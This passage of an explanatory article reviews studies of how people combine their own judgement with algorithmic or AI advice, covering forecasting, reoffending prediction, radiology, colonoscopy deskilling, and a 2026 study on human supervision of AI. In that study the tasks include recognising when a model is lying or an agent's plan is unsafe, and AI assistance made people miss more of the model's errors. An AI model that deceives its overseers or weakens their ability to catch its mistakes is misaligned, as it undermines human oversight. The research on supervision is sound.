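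*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, identifies a simpler mistake. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, using the same weights whether or not they knew something useful. The researchers call this "naïve advice weighting" and found that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

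Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of ten products. A manager knows that two of them will have promotions that are missing from the data and will add 50 units to the sales of each. The algorithm is exactly right about the other eight. When forecasting alone, the manager allows correctly for the promotions but misjudges other factors. The manager's forecasts are 20 units too high for one promoted product and four of the others, and 20 units too low for the rest.

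| Method | Average miss, in units | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 10 | 500 |
| Manager alone | 20 | 400 |
| Halfway between the two for every product | 13 | 225 |
| Manager's forecast for the promoted products, algorithm's for the rest | 4 | 80 |
| Algorithm's forecast, plus 50 for the promoted products | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the difference between the manager and the algorithm moves the forecast by 10 units on the eight products where it should not change, and by an average of only 25 units on the two promoted products, where it should move by 50. The combined forecast still has a lower squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, than either the manager's or the algorithm's. So a team can achieve complementarity while wasting much of what the person knows.

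In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. In a third, steering them away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for their private information reduced error by 34%. The third experiment's approach is close to the adjustment question that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed, described earlier.

But knowing the algorithm's inputs isn't always enough for people to use their advantage. Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and showed them 50 examples of its output before they began. One difference is that the radiologists were reading the same X-rays as the AI, so they had to work out how much of its prediction was new information.

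### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

People might find it easier to overrule an algorithm when the cases differ from those it was trained on, because its mistakes may be more obvious. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using two sets of criminal records and a set of short biographies. Participants predicted reoffending from the records and guessed people's professions from the biographies. The researchers could create a shift by, for instance, training the AI on older defendants and then testing it on younger ones as well.

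On familiar cases, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone in all three tests. On unfamiliar cases, they occasionally beat it at predicting reoffending, but only by a little. They were less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones, which suggests they noticed some of its mistakes. But with the biographies, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

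The accuracy gap between the AI and the people it assisted was smaller on unfamiliar cases. But the gap can shrink just because the AI's accuracy falls further than people's, as in the earlier example of the model and the doctor, and the AI alone may still be the better choice.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a case's details and see how the AI's prediction responded. Participants found the AI's help more useful with this tool, but it didn't improve their decisions. In the reoffending tasks, those who used it were more likely to fixate on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

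The AI systems in this study were simple by current standards, and crowdworkers have no special knowledge of reoffending. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a professional using a current model would handle a change in their own field.

### Catching the mistakes of newer models

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and a much wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 people recruited online, on tasks that included checking facts, answering questions about long texts and detecting deception. The researchers then combined the model's answers with the people's by choosing between them according to how confident the model and the people were.

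The combination of people and the model was right on 69.3% of the test questions and the model alone on 68.9%, a difference of about four questions in 952. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached at most about 78%. The actual router identified few of these questions because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

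For the questions on which the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

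Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study of tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as recognising when a model is lying or when an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

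Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. They often failed on different items, so a system that always chose whichever of them was right would have scored 78.0%. People could therefore add more to the model's accuracy here than in Xu and colleagues' study, partly because Shi and colleagues had picked tasks on which models did badly.

Assistance changed which items people got right:

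| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Rose by 7.3 points | Fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini, with most parts already answered | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Rose by 11.5 points | Rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

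A supervisor can improve on the model's accuracy only by being right where the model is wrong. People who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on fewer of the items that Sonnet got wrong, so a perfect router could reach only about 72% with them, compared with 78.0% with unassisted people. The second method would still look like a success if only overall accuracy were measured.

Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. On a lie-detection test, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong when another of its three suggestions was right. In those cases, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though the display didn't show which one Sonnet preferred. People also caught fewer detailed unsafe plans with assistance, 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds compared with 89.7% without help.

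Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the assistance caused the differences. But the drops are large and similar for both methods, and Xu and colleagues had also found that suggestions helped people mainly where the model was right.

Routing between finished answers did no better than in the earlier study. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance, it averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. This was despite the researchers using the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, which should have raised its scores.

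Neither study gave people information that the algorithm lacked, and the participants weren't experts in most of the subjects. A doctor who has just examined the patient may be less likely to abandon a correct answer. But the radiology experiment suggests that professionals can be misled too, since the AI made their assessments less accurate when they had been confident that a patient was healthy.

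### Counting the same evidence twice

For someone who reasons perfectly, extra information can never make decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how an informative AI can nevertheless do harm. They divide its effect in two:

benefit of assistance = (value of what the AI adds to the person's information) − (loss from using the AI's advice badly)

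The loss they study comes from correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rely partly on the same evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The doctor also knows that the patient has no cough, which is a third as likely in patients with the disease, so the odds fall to 1 to 3:

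(1/9) × 9 × (1/3) = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

An AI that sees only the X-ray reports 50%, based on the same shadow. This adds nothing to what the doctor knows, so the answer should remain 25%. A doctor who takes the AI's report as fresh evidence multiplies by nine again:

(1/3) × 9 = 3, or a probability of 75%

If the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 60%, the doctor would treat this patient when using the AI, even though neither the doctor's own estimate nor the AI's is above 60%. The doctor still interprets the private feature correctly, but counting the shadow twice has a larger effect on the estimate.

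Had the AI based its report on a blood test that the doctor hadn't seen, 75% could have been the right answer. The doctor therefore needs to know how much of the AI's evidence is new. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Their model assumes that the person keeps neglecting the correlation while the AI improves, and the best arrangement then depends on the overlap:

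| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

Overlap can be high even when a person has a private feature. The doctor in the example has all the information the AI has, plus some that it lacks, so the overlap is complete. Amin and colleagues also show that an AI that improves by using more of the same pool of sources keeps roughly the same overlap. In their model, the AI eventually does better alone in every row, unless people learn to use its advice better.

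The radiologists' answers fit this theory fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues described them with the formula

log(reported odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds from own information)

where a perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs and also gave it too little weight (b below d, with d close to 1). The two mistakes partly offset each other. With b at one half, the doctor in the example would multiply by 3 instead of 9 and arrive at 50%, which is still twice the correct figure.

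If people only gave the AI too little weight, its advice would do no harm. Their estimates would move in the right direction but not far enough, so any change of decision would be an improvement. Advice can make a decision worse when people count evidence twice, because this can push their estimate past the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who sees it. In an experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction had a negligible benefit. The researchers attribute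 people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

### When the AI's quality is unknown

Even a perfect reasoner may be unable to use an AI's advice safely without knowing how good the AI is. People are likely to lack this knowledge after the data change, because the AI's record on old cases may no longer apply. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder ask when a perfect reasoner who lacks it can be certain of gaining from the advice.

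In the basic model, a person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts follow them. About the AI's accuracy, they know only that the covariance between its forecasts and the truth is at least δ. If the person's and the AI's forecasts tend to agree, both may be tracking the truth, in which case the AI is useful, or both may contain the same errors, in which case following the AI could make things worse.

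If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, shared mistakes can't explain why their forecasts agree. The person can then adjust their forecast by a small amount towards the part of the AI's forecast that their own doesn't predict. Byun and Wilder prove that this improves the person's forecasts as long as the AI is better than the minimum, no matter by how much.

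If the errors may be positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only when

γ < δ · s

where γ is the highest covariance the two sides' errors could have, and s is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. Suppose s is 0.5, δ is 0.4, both sets of forecasts have a variance of 1, and the person's average squared error is also 1. The limit on γ is then 0.2:

| Highest possible covariance of errors (γ) | Guaranteed reduction in squared error |
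|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 or more | None |

For a better expert, whose forecasts are 10% error, the limit falls to 0.04. Better experts can therefore be less sure that an AI of unknown quality will help them.

In practice, people's errors do seem to be positively correlated with models' errors. Byun and Wilder found this for people and language models in forecasting and social science, and in Shi and colleagues' data the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, so a person's mistakes are more independent of a model's than a second model's are, but they are still correlated. The correlation should be lower for a person with a private feature, because the person needn't share the errors the AI makes from missing that feature. Seeing the AI's answer first would tend to raise the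 correlation again if people then repeat the AI's errors, as Shi and colleagues' participants did.

### Whether the advantage survives disuse

All these studies take the person's ability as given, but people who rely on an algorithm for long enough may lose the skill that was supposed to help when the algorithm fails.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to help spot these growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

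The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result was similar after adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral.

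This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the records don't show. The doctors may also have worked faster, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

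In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points. If AI had only made doctors worse on the days without it, we would expect detection to have risen on the days with it. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were lower. Alternatively, doctors may have become less attentive on all days, and the AI may have made up for only part of this. After adjustment, the difference between the AI colonoscopies and the original ones was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

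If the effect is real, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but either would matter to patients whose doctors have to work without the AI.

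Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study by Budzyń and colleagues for the American College of Gastroenterology. That December, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a two-page item with the same title and in the same journal as the study. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order.

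People could also stop collecting private features, perhaps sooner than they lose skill. A doctor who stops examining patients because the model's predictions are usually good enough without an examination won't see that one of them is frail. No study here measures this, but it could happen through a change in routine even if the doctor's ability didn't decline.

A hospital could watch for such losses by keeping some days free of AI, as the Polish centres did, and recording what its doctors find on those days. It would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors in the study averaged about 40, so a hospital could monitor a department this way but not an individual doctor.
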